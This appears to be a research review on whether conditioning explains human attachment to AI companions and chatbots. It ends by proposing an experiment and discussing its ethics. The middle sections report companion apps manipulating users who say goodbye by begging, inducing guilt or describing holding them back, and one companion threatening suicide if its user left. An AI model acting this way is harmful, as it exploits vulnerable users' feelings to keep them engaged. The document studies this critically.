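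The study is weak evidence that warmth doesn't matter. OpenAI's automated classifiers found more emotional language from the engaging voice than from the neutral one, but even more from the text version, so the three versions didn't form a scale from cold to warm. Participants didn't respond more emotionally to the engaging voice either. Researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, when any early effect might already have happened. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 completed the study. No group went without AI, so changes seen in all groups, such as a small fall in loneliness, could have had other causes.

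The trial did find that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Participants had to use it for at least 140 minutes in total over the month, and a few used it far longer. In the groups with the heaviest use, emotional dependence and problematic use increased, and people saw less of friends and family. The extra hours weren't randomly assigned, so they may not have caused these changes. People whose friendships are fading may turn to ChatGPT more, for example. Those with less social contact at the start did use it more, but only slightly (r = −0.09). The link between longer use and a shrinking social life was stronger (r = −0.22), but it accounted for only about 5% of the differences between people.

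Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for support, without any person reading them. They compared random users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Even among the power users, who numbered about 6,000, most showed these signs rarely or never. The signs were common in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

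A survey with 4,076 responses found small differences in the same direction. Power users were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to answer, so these proportions may not apply to users in general.

Phang and colleagues followed ChatGPT power users for up to three months and found that emotional use mostly stayed flat or declined, though it rose in a small group. If frequent conversations steadily conditioned people to seek comfort from ChatGPT, heavy users should have become more emotional with it over time. The decline may be partly an artefact, because users entered the study on an unusually busy day, perhaps during a bad week. They may also have formed their habits before the study began. We can't tell from the data whether ChatGPT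 caused the increase in the small group or something had gone wrong in their lives.

### Relief, liking and the choice to return

Conditioning requires a pleasant experience, and chatbots seem to provide one. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people reported feeling less lonely after a daily conversation with a chatbot than before it. The improvement generally shrank over the week, much as the mood benefit did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. De Freitas also reports that a companion app relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

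The relief people feel after talking to a chatbot may not make them less lonely over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian experiment that followed 296 first-semester students for two weeks. Each day, depending on their group, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, told 404 Media that people feel better straight after talking to AI, but compared this to eating candy. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had briefly met in person first and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may have favoured people. He also cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness chatbot improved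 compared with students who weren't.

Brief relief could be enough for conditioning, because conditioning depends on how a user feels while the icon is on the screen, not on how lonely she is a month later. She might come to like Robin through many small moments of comfort, even if they never improve her life. The question is whether repeated friendly conversations make people like a chatbot more.

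*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 52 students in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend for five evenings and kept a journal for another five, in random order. They rated AI as much more empathetic after the conversations than after the journal (68 compared with 52 on a 100-point scale, d = 0.74) and as a little more alive, but they didn't find it more likeable (d = −0.04) or feel more dependent on it (d = 0.11). Their self-esteem was slightly lower after the conversations than after the journal, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and only just reached significance.

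The result is weaker evidence against conditioning than it appears. With 52 people, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2, which seems plausible for a familiar product. The questions were mostly about AI in general, not the particular chatbot that had been friendly. Also, about half of the students talked to ChatGPT first and started the journal after a two-day break. Learned liking can last for months, so any fondness they had acquired would have remained when they rated AI after the journal, hiding part of the effect. The researchers took no baseline measurements that could have revealed this.

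Longer studies have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes two of them. In 2021, Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates current language models, seven times in three weeks. People found it less socially attractive over time and didn't come to see it as a friend, but the study had no control group. In a five-week trial by Chandra and others, 89 people talked to a modern chatbot about emotional and social matters every day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment rose among the daily users, but dependency didn't. This agrees with the two large trials, in which a warm manner raised mild signs of attachment and no version of ChatGPT clearly raised dependence.

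Guingrich and Graziano's own trial also looked at whether people kept using the chatbot or games once they were no longer paid to. They randomly assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day with either Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or word games such as Wordle. After three weeks, the groups didn't differ in loneliness or social health. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 22% had used the chatbot again, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had played again. Six people were still using Replika, and 26 were still playing word games.

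By then the participants had spent more than three hours with a chatbot built for companionship, so more of them should have gone back if pairing quickly created a strong urge to return. But people can play word games every day without being attached to them, and a few participants could have found Replika hard to give up even though the average was low. The participants had also joined a paid study and been randomly assigned to Replika. Many people who use companion apps in ordinary life looked for one because they were lonely or wanted someone to talk to, and the comfort may matter much more to them.

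## What do studies of companion apps show?

Users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps can pick a character that suits them, talk to it at any hour and keep it for years. Some feel closer to it than to their friends, and some grieve when the company changes it. Several of the apps try to keep people talking after they have said goodbye. The feelings in these studies are stronger than those in the trials, but their causes are harder to identify because the users chose the app and it combines comfort, agreement, memory and often a face.

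### Closeness, comfort and confidence

De Freitas groups the evidence by the four markers of attachment, the first of which is staying close. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app every day, for a few minutes to several hours. Some left it open while they worked, and others used it at lunch or before bed. People can form these habits without a bond, so ratings of closeness are more informative. Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a close family member, while ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT below every human relationship. This difference may arise because Replika produces closer bonds or because people who want a bond choose Replika.

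Surveys also suggest that people turn to companions for comfort. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support, and a third had chosen one over a person for a conversation about something important or serious. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without being prompted that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. About 90% of the students surveyed were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student groups, so many may have had nobody else to turn to. If so, the survey doesn't show whether they would have preferred Replika to an equally kind person.

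The evidence is thinnest for the secure base, which is the confidence an attachment figure gives a person to go off and do other things. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. He also notes that 18% of the surveyed teenagers practised social interactions with companions, but a teenager can rehearse a difficult conversation with an app without gaining confidence from it. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more benefit to their dealings with other people, but the Replika group as a whole did no better than the group that played word games.

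### Grief after an update

The evidence on separation distress comes largely from two chatbot updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering than GPT-4. De Freitas's team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update, as Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

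| | Replika forum | ChatGPT forum |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users wrote on forums that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Angry people have more reason to post, so the average user probably minded less than these posts suggest. Words such as "depressed" or "can't cope" also don't show that a person was ill.

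Customers complain when a company spoils any product they like, so the team also tried to distinguish grief from disappointment. They asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a favourite app, a brand, a game character, a voice assistant, a car or a pet. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion than the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and less only than a pet. This is probably the best evidence that some users feel more than a preference for a product, although people are often poor at predicting how they will react to a loss.

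The Replika update looks a little like extinction, because the companion kept its name and face but stopped providing some of what users had enjoyed. In the laboratory, learned liking tends to survive extinction, so users should have stayed fond of the companion for a while. Many felt instead that it was no longer the same companion. Their feelings seem to have depended on how it behaved, not just on its name and face. This doesn't rule out conditioning, because a manner of speaking can also be a conditioned stimulus. If so, the update removed the stimulus itself, and users missed it as they would miss a person.

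### Relief that doesn't accumulate

In the week-long experiment on loneliness, participants talked for 15 minutes each day with a companion based on GPT-4. De Freitas, who led the research, notes that their relief didn't build up from one session to the next. People felt better mainly because they felt heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot conversed.

Temporary relief from loneliness could sustain a habit better than a cure would, because a user who is lonely again the next evening has the same reason to open the app, and it works again. But lunch also relieves hunger only for a while, and few people would say that it has conditioned them in any worrying sense. The importance of feeling heard also suggests that users believed the companion understood them, a belief that a simple association between its icon and a good mood wouldn't require.

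A week is too short to show whether companions make people lonelier. De Freitas cites a panel study in which Folk and Dunn followed people for 12 months to test whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness or the reverse. This design can show which change came first, but it can't rule out a third cause of both, such as a divorce. The study also lacked a comparison group without AI. Both directions seem plausible. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which more chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, and vice versa.

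A paper by Yutong Zhang of Stanford and her colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found that the users who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026). SmarterArticles concludes that confiding in a machine has the opposite effect to confiding in a friend, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because unhappy people have more to confide. When Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives or politics with an AI, the personal conversations left emotional health only very slightly worse.

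### Goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two datasets from newer companion apps. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the researchers wanted to know how apps respond.

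"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of these replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back.

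The audit shows that such replies are common, but not that companies planned them. On Character.AI, for example, users create the characters, so a character may plead with people simply because its creator made it possessive. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else.

They then tested how the replies affect users. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages.

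| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

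All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues say that engagement rose by up to 14 times. This is true of the number of messages people sent, but it makes the effect sound larger than it was. People who got the neutral farewell sent almost nothing, so even three or four messages is a large multiple. The most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer than the neutral one. The experimenters also told participants when to say goodbye, so participants hadn't decided to leave, and anyone who wanted to hear Jessie's "one more thing" had to stay and ask.

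Afterwards, participants reported how curious, angry, guilty or interested in continuing they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages after each of the five replies but not the extra time, so angry people were probably sending short retorts. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. In 250 of the conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because people reported their feelings only after the extra conversation, which may have changed how they remembered them.

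If these replies worked because users had become fond of the companion, they should work better after a longer conversation. A further experiment with 1,160 people found no difference in how well the "one more thing" message worked after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Fifteen minutes is very short compared with a year on Replika, but the experiment shows that an app can hold someone's attention without first conditioning them to like the companion, so longer sessions are poor evidence that users have grown attached.

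The harsher replies may make the companion less likeable through evaluative conditioning, because they pair it with irritation. People who read about the arm-grabbing and begging said they would be more likely to stop using the app, but this could reflect their judgement of the behaviour rather than conditioning. The hint at one more thing did not have this effect, so a company that measured only engagement and complaints would find it the most attractive of the five.

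### Companions that ask for care

A companion's pleas to stay may work better on someone who has used it for months. De Freitas argues that people have one motivational system for seeking comfort and another for giving it to those who seem distressed. A companion that appears to suffer can engage both, so a user who leaves loses a source of comfort and also feels that she is abandoning someone in need. He calls this caregiving-system capture and predicts that it will be strongest in users who are already attached.

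The experiments with Jessie give this idea little support. Guilt had no detectable role, and of the five messages, "I exist solely for you" kept people in the chat for the least extra time. But few people would feel responsible for a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier, so the experiment wasn't a fair test of the prediction.

Longer relationships provide better examples. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with an AI when they were about 18 to 25, most of whom shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him or only used him to meet a need, even though she repeatedly swore that she loved him. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion wondered aloud if he would stop talking to her once his life improved, and he asked what worried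 her. Another woman decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but their farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

In the most extreme case, a companion on Character.AI threatened suicide if the user left. The threat frightened her, and she said she was now scared to try another relationship with an AI. Chen and Hiniker see a commercial motive behind behaviour like this, since companies profit when users invest in a relationship. That may be true in general, but someone had based this companion on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have been part of the role. Six of the 16 participants had formed their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, so such relationships also form outside specialised apps.

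Some interviews are close to what a learning theorist would expect. One woman turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to take her side against her boyfriend. This fits operant conditioning, since she confided more after her confiding met with approval, though she also had an ordinary reason to seek sympathy where she could get it. Another woman told her companion that she was afraid of dying alone with her cats, and it replied that she would be fine and "you have me". She said that this changed it in her eyes from a tool into something more like a person. The exchange fits the idea that comfort in distress matters more than cheerful company, but she described a sudden change of mind rather than a feeling that grew with repetition.

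*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied younger users through 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. Posters described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also emotional dependence, time lost from school and companions that replaced friends. They felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The dual-process account would predict this if feelings can persist against a person's better judgement. But such feelings can also arise without conditioning, as when people cry over characters in novels.

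We can't tell from these posts how common the problems are. Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts partly by keywords, and gave extra weight to combinations such as attachment with distress, or overuse with attempts to recover. Other Reddit studies have the same limitation. For example, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 entries in which people described addictive chatbot use. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports a study of 318 posts about teenagers, in which researchers found all six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. These accounts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, but teenagers who get bored with a companion after a month have little reason to post about it.

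### Are "attachment" and "addiction" the right words?

Research has not yet shown either one, according to a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo compared strict definitions with what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured. The team accepts that people form connections that matter to them, but objects that researchers use "attachment" for experiences that fall short of its four functions, such as enjoying a chatbot's company or seeing it as humanlike. Researchers also group robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models together, although a finding about one may not apply to another.

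The review defines addiction just as strictly, as losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night may do none of these. Many questionnaires don't make this distinction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some scales of "AI dependence" mix emotional dependence with functional dependence (needing the tool to get things done), while others measure emotional closeness without any sign of dependence. In a survey of 364 users cited in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, emotional attachment to AI was correlated with technology addiction, but functional attachment was not. If the emotional attachment and addiction scales both asked how much people missed the chatbot, for instance, that overlap would account for some of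 the correlation.

Defenders of the word "attachment" can reasonably reply that an attachment figure, in the strict sense, must provide comfort and security but need not receive them, so a chatbot's lack of feelings doesn't disqualify it. *Human-AI attachment* cites studies in which Replika evoked attachment behaviours similar to those between people. De Freitas can also point to the study of mourning, which compared the loss of a companion with other losses instead of just asking whether users felt attached. And Impram and Szabo's review of 12 studies can't show that attachment is absent. Their list is not exhaustive, and they had to reconstruct part of their search because the original records had not survived.

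Nobody has convincingly shown that companions provide a secure base, which Khan and Blagrove insist attachment requires, so the sceptics still seem right on that point. There is better evidence that some users seek comfort from a companion and would grieve to lose it. That is more than liking, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it because one of the four markers of attachment is missing.

Grief over losing a companion app is much weaker evidence of addiction. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support. A widow's grief, for example, doesn't show that she was addicted to her husband. Failed attempts to stop are more relevant. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study wanted to leave Kindroid, a companion app, but went back because the characters could wave and move their faces when they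 talked. His account suggests that he had some difficulty controlling his use, but not that using the app harmed him. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* applies much the same test to "dependence", which would exclude many users who now count as dependent in surveys.

### What users bring with them

Companion users may bring much of their attachment with them to a new chatbot. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 companion users and had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants saw it differently from their own companion at first, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. How someone saw their own companion strongly predicted how they came to see the new chatbot.

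Conditioning could explain this if users' learned warmth towards one companion spread to similar things, as a person bitten by one dog may come to fear others. But some people may have been quicker to see a mind in any machine even before they opened a companion app. Hwang and colleagues' result is also some evidence against the idea that users bond with one irreplaceable partner, but it isn't decisive, because someone can see two chatbots in a similar way and still want only one of them.

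The apps also combine so many features that a user's own explanation can't separate their effects. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study thought $40 was a fair price for a companion that claimed to be autistic and disliked by its family for it. The man was autistic too and felt that his family didn't understand him. He might have liked the companion because it was similar to him, because it comforted him or because he associated it with feeling better, and all three would have happened in the same conversations. Comparing apps doesn't help much either, since Replika and ChatGPT differ in their users as well as their features.

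De Freitas told Boles that he didn't know how much of the grief was due to the users themselves, who might, for example, have fewer friends offline. He suspects that both the users and the design of the apps contribute. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports a role for design, because warmth made people slightly sadder to lose an AI they had not chosen, though the effect was much milder than the grief on the Replika forum. The forum users may have been lonelier to begin with, or attachment may grow stronger over years with a companion than it can in a month.

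## How could conditioning be told apart from other causes of attachment?

To show that pairing contributes to attachment, an experiment would have to vary how often a companion accompanies good feelings and keep everything else the same. Nobody seems to have done this with a chatbot, but researchers have tested most of the rival explanations, and their results suggest what such an experiment would need to control for.

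### Feeling understood

People tend to grow close when one confides something and the other responds with understanding and care. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (2026), Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva tested whether the same happens with chatbots. Dolan describes their two experiments in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (2026). In the first, 163 Italians chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was warm, strictly factual or left on its default settings. The warm version got higher ratings on almost every measure.

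In the second experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or personal ones. The personal questions led people to disclose more. Those who disclosed more felt better understood, and those who felt better understood felt closer to the chatbot. Warm replies mattered more than the choice of questions.

This is good evidence that warm replies create closeness, but weaker evidence about why. The experimenters controlled the questions and the replies, but not how understood participants felt. A warm reply to a confession is also pleasant and comes while the chatbot is on the screen, so conditioning predicts much the same result.

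People can also feel closer to a partner who never responds to them. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students in Germany swap written answers to a series of questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers came from another student or a language model, and the researchers had collected them all beforehand, so none were replies to what the participant wrote. Participants still felt about one point closer to their partner by the end, on a nine-point scale.

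When the questions were personal and all participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's invented characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, so closeness may depend on what a partner reveals as well as on what one reveals oneself. But the comparison used only six sets of answers from each source.

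### Seeing a mind

Kleinert and colleagues also told some participants that their partner was an AI. These participants wrote shorter answers and felt less close to the partner than those who thought it was human (3.72 vs. 4.17), even though both groups read the same answers. The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which goes further than the data support. The label did not significantly change the difference between AI and human answers (p = 0.155), and closeness still rose by about a point among participants who thought their partner was an AI.

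Believing the partner is human may not always help. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. How they felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, but not on whether they thought it was human. The two studies measured different things, and someone can feel better after a conversation without feeling close to the partner.

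A user can also respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind while knowing that it is a machine. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, compare this to virtual reality, which can feel real to people who know it isn't. In their theory, people react automatically to humanlike cues even while they know the partner is artificial. If so, labels that say whether the partner is artificial are a limited test, because they change only what users know.

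People may see a mind in a chatbot partly because they want company. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people who most wanted someone to talk to on the first day tended to see Replika as more humanlike later (ρ = 0.40). Loneliness didn't predict this (ρ = 0.03). Users could also credit a chatbot with a mind because they already like it.

### Similar personalities

In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people a personality questionnaire and then had each chat with two versions of GPT-4.1. One version imitated the participant's personality and the other imitated its exact opposite. People got on better with the version that resembled them (d = 0.57), and 64% preferred it.

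Some of the preference for an AI that resembles the user comes from how the researchers measured it. Two of the six questions were about how similar or different the AI seemed, so people who merely noticed the resemblance would score higher. The similar version also sent many more positive messages than the opposite version (d = 1), presumably because most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and the opposite of an agreeable person is unpleasant. Some of the preference could therefore come from the AI being paired with pleasant words.

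An earlier experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by pairing. Its 89 participants chatted with two versions of GPT-4, one imitating an anxious person and the other a calm person. The anxious version sent far more negative messages, and on average people preferred the calm one, as conditioning would predict. But the more anxious participants were, the better they tended to get on with the anxious version (ρ = 0.30). Conditioning could still explain this if anxious people find shared worry comforting. In that case, researchers would have to ask each user how pleasant a reply was, because they couldn't judge that from its wording.

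### Familiarity and usefulness

*The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* distinguishes the mere exposure effect, in which repetition alone increases liking, from the effect of pairing. The two are hard to separate in ordinary use, because every comforting conversation with Robin also makes Robin more familiar. But familiarity alone can't explain much, since people who talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times found it less attractive over time.

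An assistant can also seem more useful over time without seeming warmer. In *PAIR* (2026), a two-week study of an assistant that people talked to about their feelings, average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Warmth ratings and the number of conversations showed no reliable trend. One participant couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it.

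The month-long ChatGPT trial is a better test of usefulness because it randomly assigned people to different topics. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared how many of the trial's participants would choose AI for discussing personal matters before and after the month.

| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI for personal matters, before | After |
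|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

A month of daily conversations about things other than personal problems did not make people want to confide in ChatGPT, so familiarity and general usefulness don't seem to be enough. However, these people had learned nothing new about how ChatGPT handles personal problems. Being willing to confide is also much less than attachment, and conversation topic had no significant effect on emotional dependence in the same trial.

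### Lonely people choosing the apps

Shi and colleagues asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. To separate the effect of choosing AI from the effect of using it, they then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of preference. The main analysis included 944 people.

Participants generally rated the AI higher than the human only if they had chosen the AI. In an automated check, the AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not participants had wanted to talk to it, so the difference probably came from the participants. The reactions of satisfied companion users therefore don't reliably predict how other people would react.

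People's initial preference for AI can't fully explain why they want to use it again. After the conversation, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human, and the difference also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human. Conditioning could produce this shift, but people could also have revised their opinion of the AI because they found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected.

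### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true at once, and most of the experiments above fit several of them. Their predictions differ more clearly in unusual situations. The table shows what should happen to a user's fondness for Robin under each explanation alone.

| Explanation | Praise is unrelated to what the user said | Robin is present but doesn't cause the good event | Robin stops being warm | Another system gets Robin's name and voice |
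|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Grows if the praise still feels good | Grows, perhaps less than if Robin were the cause | Fades slowly, if at all | Moves with the name and voice |
| Feeling understood | Little change | No change | Drops quickly | Stays with the system that understands |
| Seeing a mind | Little change, or drops because Robin seems mechanical | No change | May survive, since cold people have minds too | Moves only if the user thinks it is the same "someone" |
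| Similar personality | No change | No change | Drops if the user is warm | Stays with the personality |
| Familiarity | Grows with use, as it would without praise | Grows with use, as it would without the event | Holds steady | Moves with the name and voice |
| Usefulness | No change | No change | Holds steady if the help is as good | Stays with the better helper |
| Lonely people choosing the app | High from the start | High from the start | User looks for comfort elsewhere | User accepts whichever system comforts her |

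The most useful test is whether users grow fonder of an assistant that is present at a good event but does not cause it. Only conditioning and familiarity predict that they will, and researchers can control for familiarity by making two assistants equally familiar. There is some reason to expect an effect. *The effect of irrelevant pairings on evaluative responses* (2024) found that telling people that pairings were irrelevant weakened the pairings' influence but did not remove it, even when people tried to resist.

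Even if Robin's presence alone had no effect, conditioning could still occur in ordinary chat. On the propositional account, users should become more attached to Robin when it provides comfort than when it is merely present while something else comforts them.

Moving the name and voice to a new system has a different weakness. According to *Who's in Charge?*, users are mostly attached to the AI as they experience it, so keeping the name may preserve little of what they like. Users may also assume that two systems with the same name come from the same company and are equally good, so researchers would need to tell them that the system is new.

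### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to use a chatbot's identity as the conditioned stimulus, although one could exist under another description. The nearest is probably a study in *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014), in which 48 students got acquainted with two chatbots represented by neutral faces. They rated how much they enjoyed each conversation, how connected they felt and whether they would talk to the system again. These ratings, like those in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, combine the pleasure of the conversation with any value the chatbot's identity has acquired.

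A better experiment could use two assistants, Robin and Wren, that run on the same language model with the same instructions and differ only in name, icon and voice. Each participant would use them on alternate days for four weeks, for practical tasks such as planning meals. After the last message of each session, two short video clips would play while the icon was still on the screen. Half of the participants would see clips they enjoy on Robin days and dull ones on Wren days, and the other half would see the reverse. The researchers would schedule the clips in advance, so nothing a participant wrote could affect them.

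The main comparison is between how the two groups feel about Robin. Both groups would have used Robin equally often, received the same kind of help and watched the same number of enjoyable clips. They would differ only in which assistant accompanied those clips. Random assignment would spread lonely people across both groups. Because the clips come last, they couldn't cheer someone up mid-session and so lead the model to give friendlier replies. Each assistant would appear with 28 clips, more than the twenty or so pairings at which the effect seems to level off.

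After four weeks, participants would rate each assistant's name and icon and take an Implicit Association Test. They would then talk to both assistants without any clips, and both would give plain, neutral replies. These replies could be modelled on the neutral voice in the ChatGPT trial, whose instructions are printed in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and require the system to be "formal, composed, and efficient" whatever the user's emotional state. If participants still preferred the assistant that had accompanied the enjoyable clips, its current replies couldn't be the reason.

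People can like an assistant without being attached to it, so the researchers would also need to see what people do under stress. For example, before recording a short speech, participants could choose to spend five minutes with Robin, Wren or a human helper. If they chose the paired assistant more often than they did before an easy task, it might be serving as a safe haven. If spending time with it also made them more willing to attempt a harder speech, that would be some evidence of a secure base. The researchers could also measure separation distress by giving participants a chance to say goodbye, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

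Questionnaires could supplement these tests. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a scale that measures the connection people form with an AI that becomes psychologically significant to them. The scale is neutral on whether such bonds are good or bad, so researchers would need separate questions to measure dependence, covering neglect of other things and failed attempts to cut down.

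The researchers would repeat the tests four weeks later. Some participants should skip the first round, because rating something can weaken a conditioned preference. The researchers could then give Robin's name and voice to a different model and compare it with the same model under an unfamiliar name. They could also add two groups in which the assistant chooses the clips, to measure how much its role as the cause adds to the effect.

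### How many participants?

The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.5, about the average for laboratory conditioning, requires 16 / 0.25 = 64 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 16 / 0.04 = 400 per group.

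The larger number is safer. In *Valenced tactile information is evoked by neutral visual cues following emotional learning*, neutral faces became more likeable and trustworthy after being paired with something pleasant, but the effect on liking was about 0.2. Participants would also judge Robin by everything they had learned about it from fourteen sessions of help. Any effect on attachment would probably be smaller than the effect on liking, and detecting an effect of 0.1 would require 1,600 people per group.

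We would learn little from a small experiment that found no effect. With 64 people per group and no observed difference, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.35 to 0.35 standard deviations. With 400 per group, it would run from about −0.14 to 0.14, which would rule out the effects most likely to matter.

Researchers would need to recruit extra people for the follow-up, because some will drop out. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, about 73% of those who began answered the last survey. At that rate, they would need to start with about 88 people per group to keep 64, and about 550 to keep 400.

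### Would it be ethical?

In the experiment, researchers would try to make participants fonder of a product, and perhaps attached to it, without fully explaining how. Telling participants about the pairing in advance would encourage some to give the expected answer. A reasonable compromise is to tell them beforehand that the study may change how they feel about an assistant and that the details will be explained afterwards. The researchers would not need to pretend that the assistant is human.

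The explanation should also come soon. Kleinert and colleagues deceived some participants about whether their partner was human and all of them about whether the exchange was live. They explained this by email two weeks after data collection ended, by which time someone who took part in the first days would have waited more than three months. That delay may be acceptable after one short conversation, but not when people might have grown attached. Researchers also cannot assume that an explanation will remove the fondness, since pairings can influence people even when they know the pairings are irrelevant.

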